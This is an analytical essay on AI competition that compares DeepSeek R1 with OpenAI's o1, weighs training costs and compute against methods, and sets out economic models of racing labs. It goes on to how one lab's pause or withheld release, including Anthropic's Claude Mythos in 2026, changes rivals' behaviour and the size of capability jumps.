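| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

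R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. It was far behind o1 on factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counted 11 results that DeepSeek reported for both R1 and o1, and o1 did better on six. Two of those six measure the same programming contests in different ways, so the result is close to a tie. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well.

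### Did R1 raise the frontier?

R1's frontier step was zero because it scored between o1-mini and o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When R1 was released, o1-mini was four months old and o1 was one month old, so DeepSeek was between one and four months behind.

But if OpenAI had kept its reasoning models private, R1 might have raised the public frontier by four or five points, one of the largest steps since GPT-4. R1 scored about 140, while the best non-OpenAI model in December 2024, made by Google, scored about 135. R1 did not raise the frontier because OpenAI had already released its reasoning models.

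This assumes that DeepSeek would have built R1 without seeing o1, which is doubtful. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* treats R1 as a true replication of o1. DeepSeek also followed quickly. It used an early R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning, so it must have had one by late December 2024, less than four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

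It is less clear whether DeepSeek also learned from text written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from these models, but say DeepSeek didn't add such data on purpose. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs.

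### What did the $5.6 million cover?

DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure misleading because of those omissions, though DeepSeek had disclosed them.

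In January 2025, DeepSeek had not published the cost of turning V3 into R1, and Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, which again excluded the cost of preparatory experiments.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs, but the number for V3 is plausible. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

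$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could complete the training run in 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas and estimates about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

About a week after R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training, lost 17% of its value in one day, according to *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a post on Hugging Face. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) links the fall in technology shares to V3's reported cost and R1's low price. If a few million dollars could buy a frontier model, developers might need far fewer chips. But V3's reported cost of $5.6 million covered one successful training run, not the many experiments a company has to pay for before it knows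 what to run.

R1's price was also a poor guide to what it cost to build. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margins.

### Was R1 more than a cheaper model?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought people had overreacted to DeepSeek. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's models fit that trend. He also denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".

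Amodei's figures allow a rough test. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold per year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, a similar model should then have cost $9 million to $13 million, and V3 cost about half that. If Sonnet cost $20 million, the predicted range is $6 million to $9 million, and V3 cost only slightly less than the low end. V3 was therefore somewhat cheaper than the trend predicts, but nowhere near 100 times cheaper.

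Amodei thought the main news was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the most capable Chinese developer for over a year, so DeepSeek surprised investors more than it surprised its rivals.

The best argument that R1 was more than another step down the cost curve is that R1-Zero showed a good model could learn to reason from questions and an automatic checker. DeepSeek published the method for everyone to use. A reader commenting in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objects that Amodei's essay never mentioned R1-Zero, although the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark considered it significantly more important than R1.

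The compute savings may also have been larger for R1 than for V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but its figure for o1 is a guess. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that a chip shortage may push Chinese engineers towards such savings. Amodei drew the opposite policy lesson, that export controls had become more important. His company competes with DeepSeek and benefits from those controls, but his account of the costs agrees with the independent estimates.

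R1-Zero made an existing ability much easier to reproduce, which did more to increase the number of developers near the frontier than to advance the frontier itself. DeepSeek had also developed most of the techniques in public. It had published V2's design by mid-2024 and the method of comparing groups of answers before it built R1, so rivals that read those papers had some warning.

### How far behind is DeepSeek now?

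In his essay, which PYMNTS quotes, Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point" when several companies could build good reasoning models. He expected this to end soon, as everyone spent more on the new method.

DeepSeek does seem to have fallen further behind. In AISI's July 2026 analysis, DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on short cybersecurity tasks and probably by more than seven on a long simulated attack. Those tests cover only one field, so the comparison with R1's lag of one to four months is rough. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may have widened the gap. But Amodei was only partly right, because several Chinese companies still produce good reasoning models some months after the American labs do.

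In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It quoted Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, as saying the gap might be widening.

### Could an entrant make up for having less compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

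$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the progress shared by all developers in a period, $\nu_j$ is the developer's own advantage (the "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon_i$ is what is specific to that model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

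At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best model in the early data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the late data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute and scored 2.5 higher on the equation's scale. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but if it were ten times too high, compute would still have added 2.1, which is most of the increase. The result also held when Mertens and colleagues left out all proprietary models whose compute was estimated by outsiders.

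Better methods mattered much more for reaching modest capability. To reach a corrected score of 15%, the most efficient models from major developers needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, so the 8,000-fold reduction applies to models far below the frontier.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a tenfold private advantage in efficiency to match the leader. That is more than the whole field gained from shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024, which made compute 7.5 times as effective. On average, DeepSeek's models used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft's.

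Individual models vary much more in efficiency. After accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, about one model in ten is at least six times as efficient as its developer's typical model. That is close to the advantage an entrant would need, though some of the spread probably comes from training models for particular skills.

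The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data don't cover the compute that models use while answering. With them included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. A study of non-reasoning models can't rule out another change like the one from GPT-4o to o1.

Epoch AI considered whether developers with little compute could come up with better ideas. These developers have some reason to take risks, since a failed experiment costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. DeepSeek, for example, came up with its memory compression and its method of comparing groups of answers. But most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas and find out which ones work at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after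 adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models.

Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, except with a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. R1 shows that such a breakthrough could take little compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and the data for it took only about 5% as many chip hours as training V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. An entrant that discovered a comparable method first would still need a good base model, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that rarely finds a correct answer. V3 was close enough to the best non-reasoning models for reinforcement learning to take it past them. An entrant that starts from one of today's open-weight models would usually begin further behind.

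### Do challengers have more reason to try?

A trailing firm may have more to gain from a leap than the leader. In 1983, the economist Jennifer Reinganum modelled a race in which firms spend money on research without knowing when it will succeed, and a large enough innovation takes over the market. Success replaces profits that the leader already earns, so the leader invests less than its challengers. Suppose the leader earns $6 billion a year, a challenger earns $1 billion, and whoever makes the next breakthrough will earn $10 billion. The leader would gain $4 billion from winning, and the challenger would gain $9 billion. But the leader would lose its current profits if a challenger won, so it still has some reason to hurry.

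In the disk-drive industry, the firm whose drives stored the most data in a given space could take customers from everyone else, and Josh Lerner found in 1997 that firms behind the leader tended to innovate more. Economists disagree about whether this pattern is general. In some models, firms that are far behind give up, and there is some evidence that winning a patent race leads the winner to innovate more.

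AI has only partly followed the disk-drive pattern. The largest frontier step since GPT-4 came from a challenger, because Anthropic held the record by about one point when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. But OpenAI was hardly an outsider, and it has since often broken its own record. An AI leader can spend its revenue and investors' money on more chips, which may outweigh its weaker incentive.

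A company with plenty of chips but weak models is therefore more likely to surprise the industry than a small laboratory. Meta had both the incentive and the compute when it made a large improvement over its own earlier models with Muse Spark, but it did not reach the frontier. Going past the frontier is harder than catching up to it, because those catching up can use what others have already shown to work.

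### What can small steps do about a surprise entrant?

A cautious incumbent can make an entrant's frontier step smaller by keeping the best public model as strong as possible. Suppose an entrant has a base model 8 points below the frontier and discovers a method that adds 15. Its release would raise the frontier by 7. If the incumbent had already raised the frontier by 3 points in small steps, and the entrant had learned nothing from them, the entrant's step would be 4. The incumbent has to release those models before the entrant appears, and it usually won't know when that will be. If other labs have models nearly as good, the incumbent's releases will make little difference.

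A developer's small steps can't limit how much a new method adds, and the developer may learn little from them about how that method fails. A developer that had studied only models that answer immediately would have had little experience of reasoning that switches between languages, as R1-Zero's did. The incumbent also has no control over the entrant's safeguards. Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 35% on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 84% for o1. R1 scored poorly partly because it would write out copyrighted song lyrics on request. With the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service, R1 scored 89.3%, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without those filters.

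A lead built on compute gives cautious labs some time to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if American companies were two years ahead of China, they might be able to spend six months of that lead making their models safe. The same lead would protect them less against an entrant whose method needs little compute.

The incumbent has more influence over what happens after the surprise. In the example with no extra releases, the entrant's model is 7 points above the old frontier. An incumbent that applies the entrant's method to its own stronger base model could reach 15 points above, a further step of 8, which is larger than the entrant's. This could happen within months if the method costs as little as R1's reinforcement learning did. A cautious incumbent could release models at intermediate levels instead, but another large lab could use the same method and skip those levels.

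## What happens to the next jump while one lab holds back?

When a lab delays training or releasing a stronger model, its rivals have time to respond. They might hurry to take the lead, or relax because one competitor has become less of a threat. The lab can also accumulate unused chips, data and methods, and it might use them all at once when it starts again.

The two-lab example ignored both possibilities, because it assumed that lab B's next model would be 12 points above the old frontier however long lab A waited. Recent economics research gives some idea of how B might really behave, though it deals more with the speed of AI development than with the size of individual steps.

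### Three labs race for one prize

Gan studies rivals' reactions with the same model he used for open publication, but here the labs keep their findings private. Each of the three labs has its own chips and chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It keeps to that share for the whole race. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The race begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

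The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes early is more likely to win it. If lab $n$ finishes in month $T_n$, its chance of winning is

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

where $\kappa$ determines how much an early finish helps. Gan uses a value of 0.075 per month. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals then wins with a probability of 55%. It can still lose because customers may switch to a later model.

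A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so they also share the total danger $H$. Each extra month of delay lowers $H$ by some amount, and a racing lab accepts the delay only if that amount is at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

$N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the labs' total final value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% and a prize worth half the total, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize whatever speed they agree on.

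The difference has a large effect on how fast the labs go:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Gan therefore assumes this racing speed rather than predicting it, and calculates what a common rule would change. The result also holds only if safety research makes good use of the extra months. Without any progress in safety, a slower race would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even labs that decided together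 would have no reason to slow down.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one lab to a low research share and lets the other two respond. The table shows the results. The finishing times come from applying his equation for research speed to the shares he reports.

| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Probability of catastrophe | If the same limit applied to every lab |
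|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops delays its rivals by only two months. Its restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to every lab. Most of that reduction comes from limiting the cautious lab's own models, since Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger. If the rivals hadn't slowed down at all, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%. The cautious lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in 80.

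Rivals don't always slow down. When one lab falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. If the prize is very large, a likely winner gains proportionally less from going faster, so it can take more care. If the prize is smaller, the main effect is a closer race between the remaining labs, which makes a head start worth more. The dividing line is a prize worth three times the rest of each lab's business when there are three labs, and eight times when there are four. Gan's calibration is exactly on the line for three labs, so a very small slowdown by one lab would cause no reaction, but a larger one would make the rivals slow down.

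In the two-lab example, B's jump is slightly smaller when its research slows. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so cutting the research share from 50% to 35% makes research about 16% slower. B would advance about 10 points in a year instead of 12, and the public would face all 10 at once if A had released nothing. With A's three small releases and no pass-through, the largest step was 3 points. On these numbers, B's reaction offsets only a small part of what the public loses when A stops releasing models.

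That comparison adds releases to Gan's model, which has none. Capability rises smoothly in his race, so he can measure pace and danger but not the size of a step. He does include a "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability a lab gains in total, so it is the same whether the lab makes that gain in one AI model or ten.

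In Gan's model, labs might also respond to better safety by going faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If such measures led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the model's racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also agreed on their speed.

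### When would both firms slow down?

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and can't change it when a rival slows down or speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time.

Each firm's capability rises at a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is a race. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g$ somewhere in between, and represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness. There is no danger as long as the better model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, firm 1 earns

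$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two firms' capabilities and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits by more than the same progress by its rival lowers them.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold. They can race, or they can *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time has the same value $\lambda$ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. There are three possible results:

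| Risk above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Both race |
| $\lambda$ between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| $\lambda$ above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both can pace, and a plan to race forever no longer holds |

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. When the risk is lower than that, a firm prefers to race even if it is sure its rival would cooperate. If a firm expects its rival to race anyway, the rival's progress will hurt it whatever it does, so by slowing down it gives up the full $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth from its own progress. It will slow down alone only if the risk is higher than $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

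Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, the danger ends. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

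In the cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader waits. The leader gives up its advantage in return for an end to the race. This works only while the frontier is not too far above the safety threshold. Otherwise the leader would have to wait a long time, exposed to disaster throughout, so it prefers to keep racing. Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make cooperation more likely.

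Firms can sustain cooperation if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once the other stops. The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm releases it, after a delay $L$. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of $L(1-g)$, where $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. When the risk is in the middle range, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is low, they can't keep pacing however short the delay is, and when it is high, they can cooperate despite any delay.

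Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public got a model of similar strength. To outsiders, a lab that delays a release for safety could therefore look like one building a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could reveal a firm's progress before release and make cheating less attractive.

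Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for real AI development, so we can't use the model to determine whether today's labs are in the range where one firm's pause could lead to cooperation. The model also has only two firms, which can't learn from each other's AI models. Like Gan's race, it deals with pace and danger, and it has capability reaching the public smoothly.

### What companies plan to do if a rival moves first

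Many companies already make their precautions depend on what others do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated they might judge their own models' risk relative to competitors' models.

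The three developers set different conditions for weakening their safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm rigorously that a rival had a dangerous model without equivalent protection, and to judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and stay better protected than the rival. Google DeepMind said it might use weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security.

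Williams and colleagues doubt the argument that strict safeguards on one model achieve little in practice if criminals can get the same help from another. A company can't easily find out how capable or well protected a competitor's model is. Criminals may not know about the less protected model, or may benefit from using both. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. And if several companies each accept a small increase in risk, the total can become large even if each decision looks reasonable.

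These clauses are about safeguards, and none that Williams and colleagues quote limits how far a company may advance in one step. They still affect what a rival's jump would do to society. If B releases a much stronger model with weak protections, A may weaken its own protections in response, so the public would face a new capability from two companies instead of one.

Anthropic has become more willing to take its rivals into account. Its first policy, from 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. By October 2024 it had adopted the broader clause. In February 2026 it also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

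A lab with a large lead loses the least by pausing, so this condition makes sense for Anthropic, but it is less helpful for ending a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader's pause has a lasting effect only if both firms hold back once the follower has caught up. Under Anthropic's rule, that is when Anthropic would start again, so a rival that expects this has little reason to slow down. Anthropic's commitments that apply only if other developers do the same are closer to what the game requires, because they give a rival something to gain by holding back.

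### Can a cautious lab make its rivals hurry?

A lab that stays near the frontier and releases often might avoid these problems, but it also pressures its rivals. In a 2023 online debate, a critic of this strategy guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. He thought OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic as a competitor. Early releases then attracted money and talent to the whole field, and each new feature from one company pushed the other to add something.

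His opponent, who had recommended that a careful lab try to succeed at the frontier, agreed that this effect existed but thought it was small. Releasing a product earlier doesn't bring later breakthroughs forward by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held back ChatGPT but released GPT-4 on the same date, its researchers would have kept working in the meantime, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much. Politicians would also have started paying attention later. Once ChatGPT had set off a boom, one more competitor could add much less pressure.

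The critic replied that Anthropic mattered more than an ordinary extra competitor because nobody else was close to OpenAI at the time. He also expected the effects of early releases to grow as investment and demand for chips increased. Neither side had data that could settle the question, and the critic called his own figures vague. His argument was probably stronger for 2023 than it is now, since Google and several Chinese companies would pressure OpenAI today even without Anthropic.

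This kind of pressure can also make steps smaller, because companies that fear losing customers release their improvements sooner. The technology underlying ChatGPT was nearly a year old by the time of its release, so progress had built up that was not yet public. If Anthropic did push OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier, the public would have had a smaller jump but less time before the next one. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the earlier warning helped people more than extra time would have.

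### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

The main argument against holding back is that chips, data and methods build up while development is on hold, so progress may resume with a sudden jump. This built-up stock is called an *overhang*.

Opponents of a government pause on AI have made this argument in detail. Most proposals for a pause would stop the training of larger models but leave chip makers free to improve their products. If the computing power that a given sum can buy continues to double every two and a half years, it will grow 16-fold in ten years. If the government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Safety researchers would have spent the pause studying weaker models and would have little time to find and correct the faults of much stronger ones.

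Estimates of how much would build up during a pause vary widely. One participant in the debate calculated that a three-year pause could lead to a training run about 32,000 times as large as before, from a 64-fold improvement in chips, another 64-fold improvement in methods and an eightfold increase in spending. But if chips double in performance every two and a half years, they would improve only about 2.3-fold in three years. The 32,000-fold estimate also assumes that companies would keep improving methods and raising their budgets as they would have without a pause.

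According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to a sudden rise only if developers can catch up with where they would have been once the limit either ends suddenly or is circumvented. At one extreme, a lab that resumes after a pause jumps straight back to its original course. If progress is normally 14 points a year, a six-month pause would then lead to a jump of 7 points. At the other extreme, progress restarts at the old rate from where it stopped, so there is no jump and the lab stays 7 points behind its original course. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

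Whether a leading lab can catch up completely after a pause determines both whether the pause creates an overhang and whether the lab loses its lead. If it can catch up, it regains its lead soon after it resumes. If it can't, it loses a month of its lead for each month it pauses. So a lab can't easily claim both that its pause would create a dangerous overhang and that the pause would put it permanently behind.

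A lab that stops training is unlikely to catch up completely. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a successful model brings in revenue, investors, staff and data. AI tools also speed up the research itself. A lab that misses a year of this can't get it all back by buying more chips. But a lab that keeps training and only delays its releases loses much less, because it keeps learning to build stronger models. Its next release can then be a large step for the public.

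### What happened after pauses in other technologies

A search through records of other technologies found only one case, the land speed record, in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress from then until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during and after World War II, and once car builders could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

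Other possible examples are weaker. Optical cables improved slowly before catching up, but a technical problem rather than a ban had held them back. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there was no sign of a sudden boom from cheaper alcohol. After scientists lifted a temporary ban on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, they kept strict guidelines in place. The US Navy expanded enormously in the Second World War after years of treaty limits, but a country at war would have built many ships anyway.

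A rebound might be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely. A ban can also drive away investors and researchers, who take time to return, and it reduces demand for the chips and other supplies that would have to accumulate for a rebound to happen.

These reasons apply much less to a single AI lab. A company can end its own pause in a day without a change in the law. If investors and researchers lose patience, they can move to its rivals. Chip makers would lose little demand. The historical record is therefore better evidence about a pause by a whole industry than about a few months' wait by one company.

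### How much time does a pause gain?

A pause can keep some of its benefit despite a rebound. Defenders of a pause point out that powerful AI will probably still arrive later than it would have without one, even if progress is faster afterwards. They also doubt that developers could use up a large overhang within months, because new data centres, experiments and training runs take time.

Gan's equation shows how growing compute reduces the gain. He assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months however much of it goes into research. If the lab spends a share $x$ on capability research, it finishes after $T$ months, where

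$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

$T$ is 18 months at the racing share of 50%. Halving the share to 25% raises $T$ only to 22.1 months. The lab does its research more slowly at first but has more chips for the later stages.

A complete pause has a similar effect. Suppose a lab stops capability research for the first 12 months while its compute continues to double every six months, and then resumes at the 50% share. On the same assumptions, it needs about 11 more months and finishes at about month 23. The pause delays the finish by about five months, but the lab then makes the same total progress in about 11 months instead of 18.

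The pause would give somebody who wants more time before very powerful AI exists five extra months. But models from the middle of the race would have seven fewer months before much stronger ones replaced them, which is a loss for somebody who thinks the most useful safety research requires those models. The pause might still be worthwhile if the lab spent its 12 months on safety, depending on how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

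### One lab's pause and everyone's pause

If only one lab stops, its rivals keep using chips and developing methods, so the frontier keeps moving. Far fewer unused chips and methods accumulate across the industry than if every lab had stopped. When the lab resumes, its own next step may still be large.

Suppose labs A and B both have models that score 100, and each normally gains 14 points a year. The table shows what happens when A releases its next model after a six-month pause, depending on whether B also pauses and how well A catches up. If both pause, B's model doesn't change during the pause. In the last row, A releases its model before B releases a new one.

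| Who pauses | How A resumes | A's new model | Best earlier model | A's own step | A's frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Catches up halfway | 103.5 | 107 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Only A | Catches up completely | 107 | 107 | 7 | 0 |
| Only A | Catches up and adds a new method worth 5 points | 112 | 107 | 12 | 5 |
| Everyone | Catches up halfway | 103.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone | Catches up completely | 107 | 100 | 7 | 7 |

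When A pauses alone, catching up doesn't move the frontier, but A's safety team has to deal with a model 7 points stronger than the last one A built. A can copy some of B's methods as well as use its stored-up chips, so it is more likely to catch up completely than after a general pause. A raises the frontier only if it has something B lacks, as in the third row.

If B went from 100 to 107 in one release during the pause, the public has already faced a 7-point step, which A could have made smaller by releasing its own models.

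The size of the next jump also depends on what A does with its chips. If A cancels its orders, rivals may buy the chips and advance faster. If A keeps buying chips and uses them to serve customers, its rivals can't have them, and A can switch them all to training when it resumes. This keeps A in a stronger position, but it also makes a larger step by A possible. A can reduce that step by training and releasing several intermediate models when it returns, although it will then take longer to catch up.

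A general pause keeps rivals from moving ahead, but it can also give smaller developers time to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. Having more companies at the frontier could make the race harder to control afterwards. In Gan's calibration, two competing labs would use 11% of their compute for capability research, three would use 50%, and four would use 95%, the model's maximum.

A rule could also stop each lab at the same capability level instead of on the same date. Each lab would wait there until it could show that it understood its model well enough to continue. The leader would lose some of its lead, but nobody could overtake it by ignoring the requirement. To avoid a jump when the rule ends, AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually.

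## What happened when labs held back in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each temporarily withheld a strong model from the public and also delayed training. The relevant questions in each case are what rivals released in the meantime and whether the next capability step the public saw became smaller. Anthropic announced its latest delay only on November 30, so most of that delay's effects are still to come.

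### Claude Mythos, February to June

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got an Anthropic model of similar strength. Some of that time was probably ordinary pre-release testing. But in April, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Anthropic said it did not intend to offer the model to the general public and gave access only to selected companies. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added safeguards that block answers in some high-risk areas. It then had to disable the model for all customers to comply with a US order, which interrupted public access.

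OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was strong in cybersecurity, the field that worried Anthropic most. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and GPT-5.5 had the same success rate. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, but ten attempts are too few to show a clear difference, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

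By scaling01's estimate, if Anthropic had made Mythos Preview public on April 7, that release would have accounted for most of the 3.2 points that GPT-5.5 Pro added to the public frontier. Keeping the model private therefore made the largest public step that spring slightly larger, and meant that OpenAI rather than Anthropic took it. Releasing Mythos Preview in February would probably have produced a larger step than releasing it in April, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro didn't come out until March. But the estimate for Mythos Preview is too uncertain to confirm such small differences.

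The delay was expensive for Anthropic, which certainly gave up sales during months when it could have offered one of the best models in the world. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei as writing on X in October that Anthropic had also probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public record suggests a shorter lead in overall ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had a similar score, 58 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's staff must have had GPT-5.5 for some of that time. Anthropic may have been further ahead in particular skills.

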